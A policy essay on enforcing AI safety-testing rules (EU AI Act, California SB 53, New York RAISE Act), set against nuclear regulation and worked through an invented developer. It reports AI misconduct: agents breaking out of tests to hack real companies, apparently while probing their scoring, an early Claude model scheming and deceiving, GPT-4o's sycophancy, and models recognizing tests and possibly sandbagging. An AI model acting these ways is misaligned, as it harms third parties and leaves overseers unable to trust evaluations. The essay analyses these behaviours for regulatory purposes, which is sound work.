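Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did, since a developer that knew the test questions could prepare the model for them. The NRC has no power quite like this. The AI Office can test the product itself, whereas the NRC had to argue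 with TVA over an imperfect model of the stuck valve at Browns Ferry.

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are formally requests, a developer that ignores one can face a fine.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and EU representatives in Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention the testing duty in Article 55. To make a developer improve its tests, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model first and find a serious concern, or get the developer to agree.

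The AI Office and a developer can reach agreement through a "structured dialogue", which the Office may hold before it requests information, access or repairs. Before seeking access to a model, for example, the Office can ask how the developer tested it internally. If the developer offers, during talks about repairs, to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This process resembles the mediation that ended the Quad Cities case.

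Even before it opens a case, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs a "prima facie finding" that the developer infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence at first sight supports a finding of infringement. The NRC's "adequate evidence" standard is similar, but the NRC can also order a plant to deal with a hazard when it suspects no violation. If a model passed every required test and still proved dangerous, the Commission would have to use its general power to request a recall.

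### Fines and the right to reply

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, far more than the $3.1 million that Boeing paid.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so, as in the nuclear industry, missing a dangerous fault is not in itself an offence. When setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the developer has made. The article does not guarantee a lower fine for a developer that found the problem itself, although officials could probably consider this when deciding what is proportionate.

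Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

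The regulation does not describe a meeting like the NRC's conference. Some disputes, such as the one over Entergy's laboratory trials at Waterford, are hard to settle in writing. The AI Office could question a developer's engineers in a structured dialogue, but outsiders have no right to watch.

Authorities need skilled staff to use these powers. Access to a model's weights, for example, is of little use if nobody is free to examine them. Agence Europe, reporting on the EU AI Office's preparations, put its staff at 140, including 40 working on AI safety. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

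### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), relies mainly on developers' own promises. It applies most fully to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

According to AGORA's summary, *California SB 53*, these companies must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish reports on their models. The framework must explain how the company tests for such risks and responds to them. A company that violates its own framework can face a penalty. Criterion V also requires nuclear plants to follow their own procedures, but those procedures must include criteria for success. In California, the state can enforce little if a developer's framework is vague.

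Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests, according to the official digest that CalMatters reproduces. The exemption may encourage candour, but it also prevents outside researchers from learning which tests failed.

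California's law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control over a model if someone is injured or killed, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke deception. A developer might therefore not have to tell the state if its model broke into another company's computers during an evaluation.

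The Attorney General enforces the law by suing the developer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the full set of duties. The law does not let the state recall a model.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows larger fines for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

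| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing duty | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Assess catastrophic risks and follow a published framework | Follow a published safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The European Commission, through the AI Office | The Attorney General | The Attorney General, with a new state office |
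| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| When the developer can respond | In writing, after preliminary findings | In court | In court |

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

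OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model had done well in its standard evaluations, and people who used it in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results. It released the update and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

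Two of the five kinds of testing failure occurred here. A necessary test was missing, and managers discounted a warning, much like the engineer who blamed ice for the sticking valves. OpenAI also attributed the sycophancy to a new training signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of another signal that kept it in check. People sometimes reward flattery, so the trial had the same weakness as the training because it also relied on what users liked.

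OpenAI promised to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when its metrics looked good. That addresses both the decision to release and the missing test, though the company would still have to anticipate the next unwelcome behaviour before it could measure it. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general urged OpenAI and other developers to test for sycophantic and delusional answers before release and to allow independent audits.

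The EU's testing duties did not apply until August 2025, so they could not have covered the original decision, but they might cover a similar one today. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include harmful manipulation, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission would have to show that flattery on this scale was a systemic risk, which would be hard unless many people had been harmed. California's law would almost certainly not apply, because its threshold for a catastrophe is too high.

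### Tests that attacked real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when run as AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

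METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scoring worked. Early reports differed on the motive. The Next Web, for example, wrote that the models had attacked to steal the evaluation's hidden answers. A developer can move the answers somewhere safer, but that may do little to stop agents that are investigating the scoring system.

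On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had set up the tests incorrectly, giving the models real internet access when they should have been working in a simulation. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

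The wrong setting explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why the models attacked real organizations or why months passed before the disclosure. Dominion's first inquiry at V.C. Summer also left part of the failure unexplained. A company can remain responsible for work it gives to a contractor. The NRC can cite a plant for its contractors' violations, and the AI Act likewise places the duty to evaluate on the model's developer.

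In a speech on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, also mentioned similar incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, Punto Informatico reported. The agents had attacked several companies as well as European, Australian and US websites.

In one sense these evaluations worked, since they were meant to measure hacking ability and the models clearly had it. The containment failed. Other industries have had this problem too. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps. A company that deliberately provokes dangerous behaviour needs to check its containment as carefully as it checks what it is testing.

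### The Commission's questions

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them. The Commission could not enforce the Act until 2 August.

In late August the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to the larger group and covered copyright and training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

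Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about the incidents, asking how many had occurred, which models were involved, and which incidents had affected Europe.

Virkkunen's reason, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), was that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though the companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires. She added that developers were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This seriously limits any reporting duty. A nuclear plant operator can normally tell the NRC which machine failed, but an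 AI developer may have to search the records of hundreds of agents to discover that anything happened.

The companies replied on 24 November, KultureGeek reported. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. This pace is not especially slow for a safety regulator. The NRC had been enforcing nuclear rules for decades and still took six months to issue its preliminary finding on the loose screw at Waterford.

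### Does the Act apply to a test?

The Commission's first difficulty may be showing that it has jurisdiction. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and some lawyers think it does not.

A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing. But the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

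Article 55 gives the second argument some support because it requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. The exemption also helps a developer less if the model was already on sale. The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, so the Commission could argue that OpenAI was testing an existing product. That argument would not work for a model that nobody outside the company had used.

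The official's position has a practical weakness even if the courts accept it. If the rules apply only once a model has escaped, the AI Office cannot use them to inspect the container beforehand. If two developers ran equally careless tests, only the one whose agents attacked somebody would be subject to the Act. The NRC's colour grades have a similar flaw, but the NRC can at least cite a plant for the bad test itself.

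Any penalty would also be politically difficult. Bloomberg noted that President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. But Virkkunen said that several US states were investigating too.

### When a test finds the fault before release

In 2025 Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model schemed and deceived people so often in these tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even within the company. Anthropic reported this in May 2025, when it released a later version. Anthropic linked the behaviour to the early version's willingness to obey harmful instructions, and said that further training had largely fixed this.

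Safety evaluations are meant to find problems like this, and the NRC would normally give a company credit for finding one. However, Apollo could only advise Anthropic, and no law then required Anthropic to follow the advice or tell the public about it. The European Commission can now demand such results under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, and California requires large developers to describe how much outside evaluators were involved.

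The developer still decides first whether a repaired model is safe enough, often while its competitors are releasing theirs. Virkkunen told reporters there was a clear danger that companies under pressure would sell products they had not tested enough. She added that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. That seems reasonable, but a regulator that relied on this rule would give developers a reason to describe their systems as less dangerous.

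### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities, so an established safety regulator, NHTSA, already oversees its software. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop sign out. NHTSA opened an inquiry the next month. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and sign were not visible from the car.

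School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing cars. By early December the school district had counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. Five occurred in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates to fix the problem. The district asked the company to stop operating near schools while children were travelling, but Waymo declined.

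On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions about the violations and the updates. Two days later, the company said it would file a voluntary recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. A recall of driverless cars can consist of only a software update. Waymo had already installed this one by mid-November, so the recall mostly documented a repair that was nominally complete. The company said it knew of no injuries.

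As with other recalls, NHTSA did not have to show that Waymo had tested its software badly, or that any rule required a test with school buses. The Commission can also ask a developer to recall a model, but the argument over jurisdiction did not arise in Waymo's case because its cars were carrying passengers on public streets. Waymo promised a recall less than two months after the inquiry opened.

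After the recall, the school district recorded more violations that winter, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Officials could tell that the repair was inadequate because cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and Waymo had no control over those recordings.

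## How the enforcement steps would apply to AI developers

No authority has yet publicly taken an AI developer through every step the NRC uses, from protective action to a penalty. A hypothetical failure can show which of those steps would work. Everything about the company described here, including the numbers, is invented.

### An invented case: Larkfield

Larkfield is a developer with annual sales of €2 billion. Before releasing a new model, it hires a contractor to test whether the model could break into the systems that control waterworks. The contractor sets 200 tasks on simulated networks. It allows the model ten minutes per task and doesn't provide any of the software hackers normally use. The model completes 12 tasks, or 6 percent.

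Larkfield has promised in its published safety framework to test its models under conditions that a skilled user could create, and to add safeguards to any model that completes at least 20 percent of the tasks. This model completes 6 percent, so Larkfield adds none. The contractor mentions in an appendix that the model wrote in nine trials that the exercise looked like a test, but nobody at Larkfield follows this up. The company publishes a report stating that the model gives attackers no meaningful help, and releases the model in March.

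Nineteen days later, some users connect the model to ordinary security software and leave it running overnight on a practice network. By morning the model has taken over the whole network. They tell Larkfield and post the result online. As far as anyone knows, nobody has attacked a real waterworks.

### Making the model safe

Protective action could be quicker here than in most industries because Larkfield runs the model on its own computers and can block long unattended runs for every customer within hours. The FAA had to wait for mechanics to inspect 171 aircraft. Security companies may be using the model to find and repair the same kinds of flaw, and Larkfield could exempt them from the block after checking who they were.

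An NRC official would probably ask for a written commitment to do this, and issue an order if the company refused. AI regulators could do less. The European Commission would need evidence of an infringement before ordering interim measures, and on the nineteenth day nobody knows whether Larkfield broke a rule. California could not order a recall. In this case, AI regulators would most need the NRC's power to act on a hazard without evidence that a rule was broken.

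If Larkfield had published the model's weights for anyone to download, officials could not have retrieved the copies by issuing an order, and could only have warned the waterworks.

The regulator also has to hear about the fault. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Larkfield's users posted their result online, but other users who find a fault might not know whom to tell. AI regulators could easily copy the NRC's practice of accepting requests for action from anyone.

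### Which rule did Larkfield break?

A ten-minute limit is not obviously wrong, because short trials let a contractor run more of them for the same money and no agreed standard specifies how long a model should have. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) described current adversarial testing methods as unstandardized. The AI Act requires "state of the art" evaluation, but Larkfield could probably find an expert to testify that ten minutes meets that requirement. Like the maker that tested its valves only at room temperature, the company may have missed a serious danger without breaking any general rule about testing.

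A regulator would have a stronger case under Larkfield's own framework, in which the company promised to test under conditions that a skilled user could create. Within nineteen days, users with ordinary software had created harsher conditions than the ones Larkfield tested. In California, that could be enough for a penalty.

This is only a partial answer, because Larkfield broke a specific promise. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", it might not have broken its promise. A law that enforces whatever developers write gives them a reason to commit to less. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring frameworks to specify details such as the time, tools and number of attempts that the model gets and the result that triggers safeguards, while letting the developer choose the figures. Officials could then compare frameworks and ask why one company allows ten minutes when others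 allow a day.

### Grading and grouping the violations

The NRC's severity levels would carry over fairly well. Larkfield's mistake had no known consequences, but in a credible scenario it could have had serious ones. If the company takes two days to block overnight runs, the model will have gone without the promised safeguards for 21 days. By analogy with a broken safety system at a reactor, the violation would be level II or III, depending on whether three weeks counts as an extended period.

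The NRC's colour ratings would not work for AI developers. NRC staff can estimate how much a broken valve adds to the risk of core damage because they know a good deal about how reactors fail. To do the same for Larkfield, they would have to know how many people would have tried to attack a waterworks, how often the model would have made the difference, and how much damage would have followed. Their estimate could easily be wrong by more than a factor of a hundred, which is the difference in added risk between the highest green finding and the lowest red one.

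Larkfield might not even have to report the fault. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, and no system for reporting near misses with AI is in wide use. A dangerous capability that users find before criminals do is a near miss, and aviation and nuclear regulators learn a great deal from near misses in their own industries.

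A regulator could group three violations into one problem: testing under the wrong conditions, ignoring the nine remarks, and publishing a misleading report. Larkfield might defend the report by saying the 6 percent figure was accurate. The NRC is lenient about results that later prove wrong, but Larkfield's conclusion that the model gave attackers no meaningful help went beyond its evidence from the start.

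It is less clear how to count the violations. The regulator could charge Larkfield for one bad evaluation or for 200 badly run tasks. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, the total could be $1 million or $200 million. Similarly, Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether harm from one model across many deployments counts as one incident or many.

### Finding out why the test missed it

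Investigators have an advantage over those who examine a burst vessel, because they can copy the model and repeat the original test as often as they like, changing one condition at a time.

| Conditions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ten minutes, no extra software (the original test) | 6% |
| Six hours, no extra software | 11% |
| Ten minutes, with security software | 9% |
| Six hours, with security software | 41% |
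| The same, with the model's recognition of tests suppressed | 42% |

The model was dangerous only when it had both time and tools. If Larkfield had lengthened the trials without also giving the model tools, it would still have scored well below the 20 percent threshold, and the company would have released it without safeguards.

The table does not explain why Larkfield accepted such a weak test. Suppose its emails show that a manager cut the contractor's schedule from three weeks to one, to release the model before a competitor's. The underlying cause would then be that nobody responsible for safety could delay a release. A new time limit would not correct that, and the next rushed evaluation might miss something else.

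The last row covers another explanation, that the model did badly because it recognized the test. Recognizing the test made almost no difference here, but real cases may be much less clear.

### When a model recognizes a test

Unlike a pipe in a pressure test, an AI model may behave differently when tested than in service, because it may be able to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use, drawing on a collection of 746 records. Each model was scored by how reliably it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

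The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked. They do not measure how often models do this unprompted, or whether it changes their behaviour. Other studies suggest that recognizing a test often may not change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do, and another that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

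Anthropic tried to measure the effect directly in Claude Opus 4.6 and published the results in February 2026. Its researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts that indicated a test with its activity on prompts that did not, then suppressed the difference while the model worked. One of the four versions they tried moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. The other three had smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail and sabotage, misbehaviour stayed close to zero.

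The researchers also gave the model two sets of biology tasks, which are closer to Larkfield's problem. If the model had been hiding its knowledge in tests, its scores should have risen when the researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. The scores did not change significantly, which is reassuring, but the method did not remove that recognition completely. Anthropic also searched 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance. It found no explicit cases but warned that subtle ones "could easily go undetected".

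Newer models still recognize tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognized tests at significant rates and did not always say so, and that Claude Sonnet 5, by Anthropic's own comparison, mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, says that Anthropic relies largely on its own models to grade the tests, so agreement between the models may reflect shared assumptions.

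Even occasional underperformance would make a clean result much less reassuring. Suppose an evaluation finds a dangerous capability nine times in ten when a model performs normally, but one dangerous model in five underperforms in tests and always passes. The evaluation then misses 28 percent of dangerous models instead of 10 percent. Nobody knows whether the real share is one in five, one in a thousand or zero, and nobody can tell from the test results alone.

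Regulators have already dealt with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen had installed the software deliberately, so it was easy to assign blame. An AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently when tested, so it would be unfair to treat the developer like Volkswagen.

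A regulator could instead ask whether the developer had a warning. The NRC counts warnings from the industry as missed opportunities, and developers have been publishing findings about test recognition for more than a year. Larkfield also had nine remarks from its own trials. They turned out to be unrelated to the low score, but Larkfield did not know that when it ignored them. It could have reported how recognizable each test was alongside the results, as Li and colleagues recommend, and repeated its most important tests with recognition suppressed. Suppressing recognition requires access to the model's internals, which an outside contractor may not have.

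### Who answers for the evaluator, and who checks the explanation

Larkfield's contractor also tests models for two other developers, and gave their models ten minutes per task too. The NRC's rule that licence holders answer for their contractors fits Larkfield's case. Larkfield chose the contractor, shortened its schedule and received the appendix, so it should not escape a penalty by blaming the contractor.

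The rule does little to protect customers of the other two developers. The contractor now knows that its test can miss a dangerous capability, but its agreement with Larkfield may forbid it to say so. The EU and state laws put their main duties on developers. If evaluators also had to report flaws in their tests, as suppliers of nuclear parts must report defects, the regulator could warn the other developers before their users discovered the problem.

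The contractor also depends on developers for its next job. Stein and colleagues conclude from research on auditing that auditors chosen by the company they examine tend to be lenient. They would use such auditors only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardized, which is not yet true of tests for dangerous capabilities.

Someone then has to judge Larkfield's account of the cause. The company would rather blame a ten-minute limit, which it has already changed, than a manager who wanted to beat a competitor. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), EU rules require developers of the most powerful models to investigate incidents, and the code of practice calls for structured reports from them. But the AI Act leaves the Commission to decide whether to act on what these developers find, and companies that provide AI systems have no specific duty to report what their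 investigations find.

To check Larkfield's account properly, officials would have to repeat the tests, read the records and interview the people involved. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, and that a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU might need hundreds. The EU's AI Office reportedly has 40 people working on safety, so a dozen would be almost a third of them. An office that small can investigate a few cases well, but it would have to accept most developers' explanations without checking them.

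### The conference and the penalty

An NRC-style conference would suit this case because the main dispute is technical. Larkfield might show recordings of three refusals to argue that the model usually refused to attack networks. Officials should ask how many attempts the company had recorded, as NRC staff did with Entergy's laboratory videos. The contractor should attend too, since only its staff can say what they would have done if they had been given three weeks.

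Opening the meeting to the public would be harder than in the nuclear industry, because explaining how users got the model to take over a network could help criminals in a way that explaining how a screw worked loose would not. The regulator could discuss the method in private, as the NRC does with sensitive material, and publish the rest.

By the time of the conference, Larkfield has blocked the dangerous use, retested its other models and given its head of safety the power to delay a release. Under the NRC's approach, it would earn credit for this corrective action. It would probably get none for identifying the fault, because users found it after the company had missed the nine remarks. If the case were level III and Larkfield had a clean record, it would normally pay no penalty. At level II it would pay the base amount.

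AI regulators have no such table. The Commission could fine Larkfield up to €60 million, or 3 percent of its sales, but the company could not have known in advance how much smaller its fine would be if it found the fault itself. Publishing a discount would be an easy improvement. The discount should cover faults that developers find by continuing to test after release, since a harder test in the first week might have found the fault before Larkfield's users did.

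### Rival proposals

Several researchers want to change who tests models or what happens after a failure, rather than adopt the NRC's steps as they are.

Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine settings, including aircraft certification, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies were most involved where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and the checks were expensive. The researchers therefore want public bodies to take a direct part in evaluating critical risks, especially when this requires access to a model's internals. Private firms could do more routine work under public supervision. The researchers also suggest paying public and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees, and linking audit results to enforcement.

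In Larkfield's case, government testers would have run the waterworks evaluation or judged its results. They could have asked for more time without worrying about losing a contract. But they might also have thought ten minutes was enough, and the regulator would then have been investigating a failure that its own colleagues had missed, as happened with the FAA and Boeing. The study compares who does the auditing in each industry, but it did not measure whether public auditors catch more faults.

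*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a three-phase process. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that its model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. A government agency would help contain the danger. It could then investigate the cause and make every relevant developer improve its safeguards.

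This would fill two of the largest gaps in the Larkfield case. The company would have to report the users' discovery by the next day, even though nobody had been hurt. Ortega gives an example from the NRC, which already works this way. In 2024, a nuclear operator in Connecticut reported that a secondary containment, a backup barrier against radiation, had been out of action for eight hours, with no sign that the reactor was in danger. The agency could also make the contractor's other two clients change their tests.

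However, Ortega's proposal gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. He acknowledges this and suggests that officials could review each document before release and insist on certain broad claims. He does not address whether an agency would have the technical capacity to carry out the investigations. His proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would miss a dangerous model that a developer kept for its own staff.

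Courts could do some of this enforcement instead. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the US, because judges can use them as evidence of what a reasonable company would do. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find a ten-minute limit too short even if every developer used it.

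Kierans and colleagues also want developers to document the capabilities they discover and the safety decisions they make throughout development. In return, certified companies could get a cap on their liability, as US nuclear operators have had since 1957. If a criminal had used Larkfield's model to damage a waterworks, the waterworks' owner could have sued Larkfield, with the framework, the appendix and the manager's emails as evidence. Nobody has suffered a loss in this case, so probably nobody can sue. The researchers accept that liability comes too late to prevent every harm and that regulation is needed alongside it. Their documentation rules would still make it much easier to find out who shortened the schedule.

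The remaining proposal is to investigate incidents without assigning blame. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should follow aviation in separating incident reports from liability and setting up independent investigators. Without this separation, according to the paper, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicize them.

An independent investigator could ask the Larkfield employee who read the appendix why she told nobody, and she could answer without helping to build a case against her employer. It could also examine whether the regulator should have noticed the weak test. But the investigator, like the NTSB, could not make Larkfield change anything. AI regulation could have both an investigator and an enforcement agency, as US aviation does, though they would compete for the same few experts.

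These ideas are mostly compatible. For a case like Larkfield's, Ortega's duty to report near misses and the power to correct a shared test would add the most to the NRC's steps, because existing AI laws are weakest in those two areas.

### Objections to penalizing developers

A developer that expects a penalty may hide its failures. Larkfield had no chance to, but a company whose own staff found the fault could repair it and tell nobody. This is a serious concern because an AI regulator depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

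Removing penalties would not solve the problem, though. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that existing databases of AI incidents are voluntary, and cites research that found a lack of incentives for disclosure. A regulator that can fine companies can encourage them to come forward by offering to cancel the fine. It should reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment and delay, as in the General Motors case, so that companies are punished less for coming forward than for staying silent.

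Fines may also be too small to deter developers. If Larkfield's model earns €10 million a week, cutting the evaluation by two weeks brings in an extra €20 million. If the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum fine of €60 million, the expected fine is €15 million, which leaves an expected gain of €5 million. The expected gain could be much larger under California's law, which caps fines at $1 million per violation.

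A regulator can do more than fine a company, as the FAA did when it limited Boeing's production. If Larkfield also expected to lose the model for eight weeks whenever it was caught, the expected cost of the shortcut would rise to €35 million, and taking it would no longer make financial sense. But a regulator must withdraw a model in response to the danger, not as a substitute for a larger fine, so this deterrent works only when the fault is serious enough to justify withdrawal.

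Critics can also argue that the NRC's methods suit a slow, standardized technology. A reactor may use the same type of valve for forty years, while a developer may replace a model within months, long before an investigation like the one at Watts Bar would finish. Kierans and colleagues, who favour learning from other industries, also note that AI models, unlike aviation software, can gain unforeseen capabilities and pose risks while still in development.

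This objection holds for the NRC's numerical risk grades and its slowest investigations, but it is much weaker against the basic enforcement steps. A regulator does not need decades of failure data to block a dangerous use, hold a company to its published promises or ask why a manager shortened a test. Some technical methods also transfer to AI. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which hazard analysis from aviation and medical devices found dangers in machine-learning systems, though it needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

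AI investigations could also be faster than nuclear ones. Investigators with enough computers could rerun Larkfield's 200 tasks in a day, without building a test rig like Entergy's. They should aim to establish the cause before the company tests its next model, because otherwise the contractor may give that model ten minutes too.
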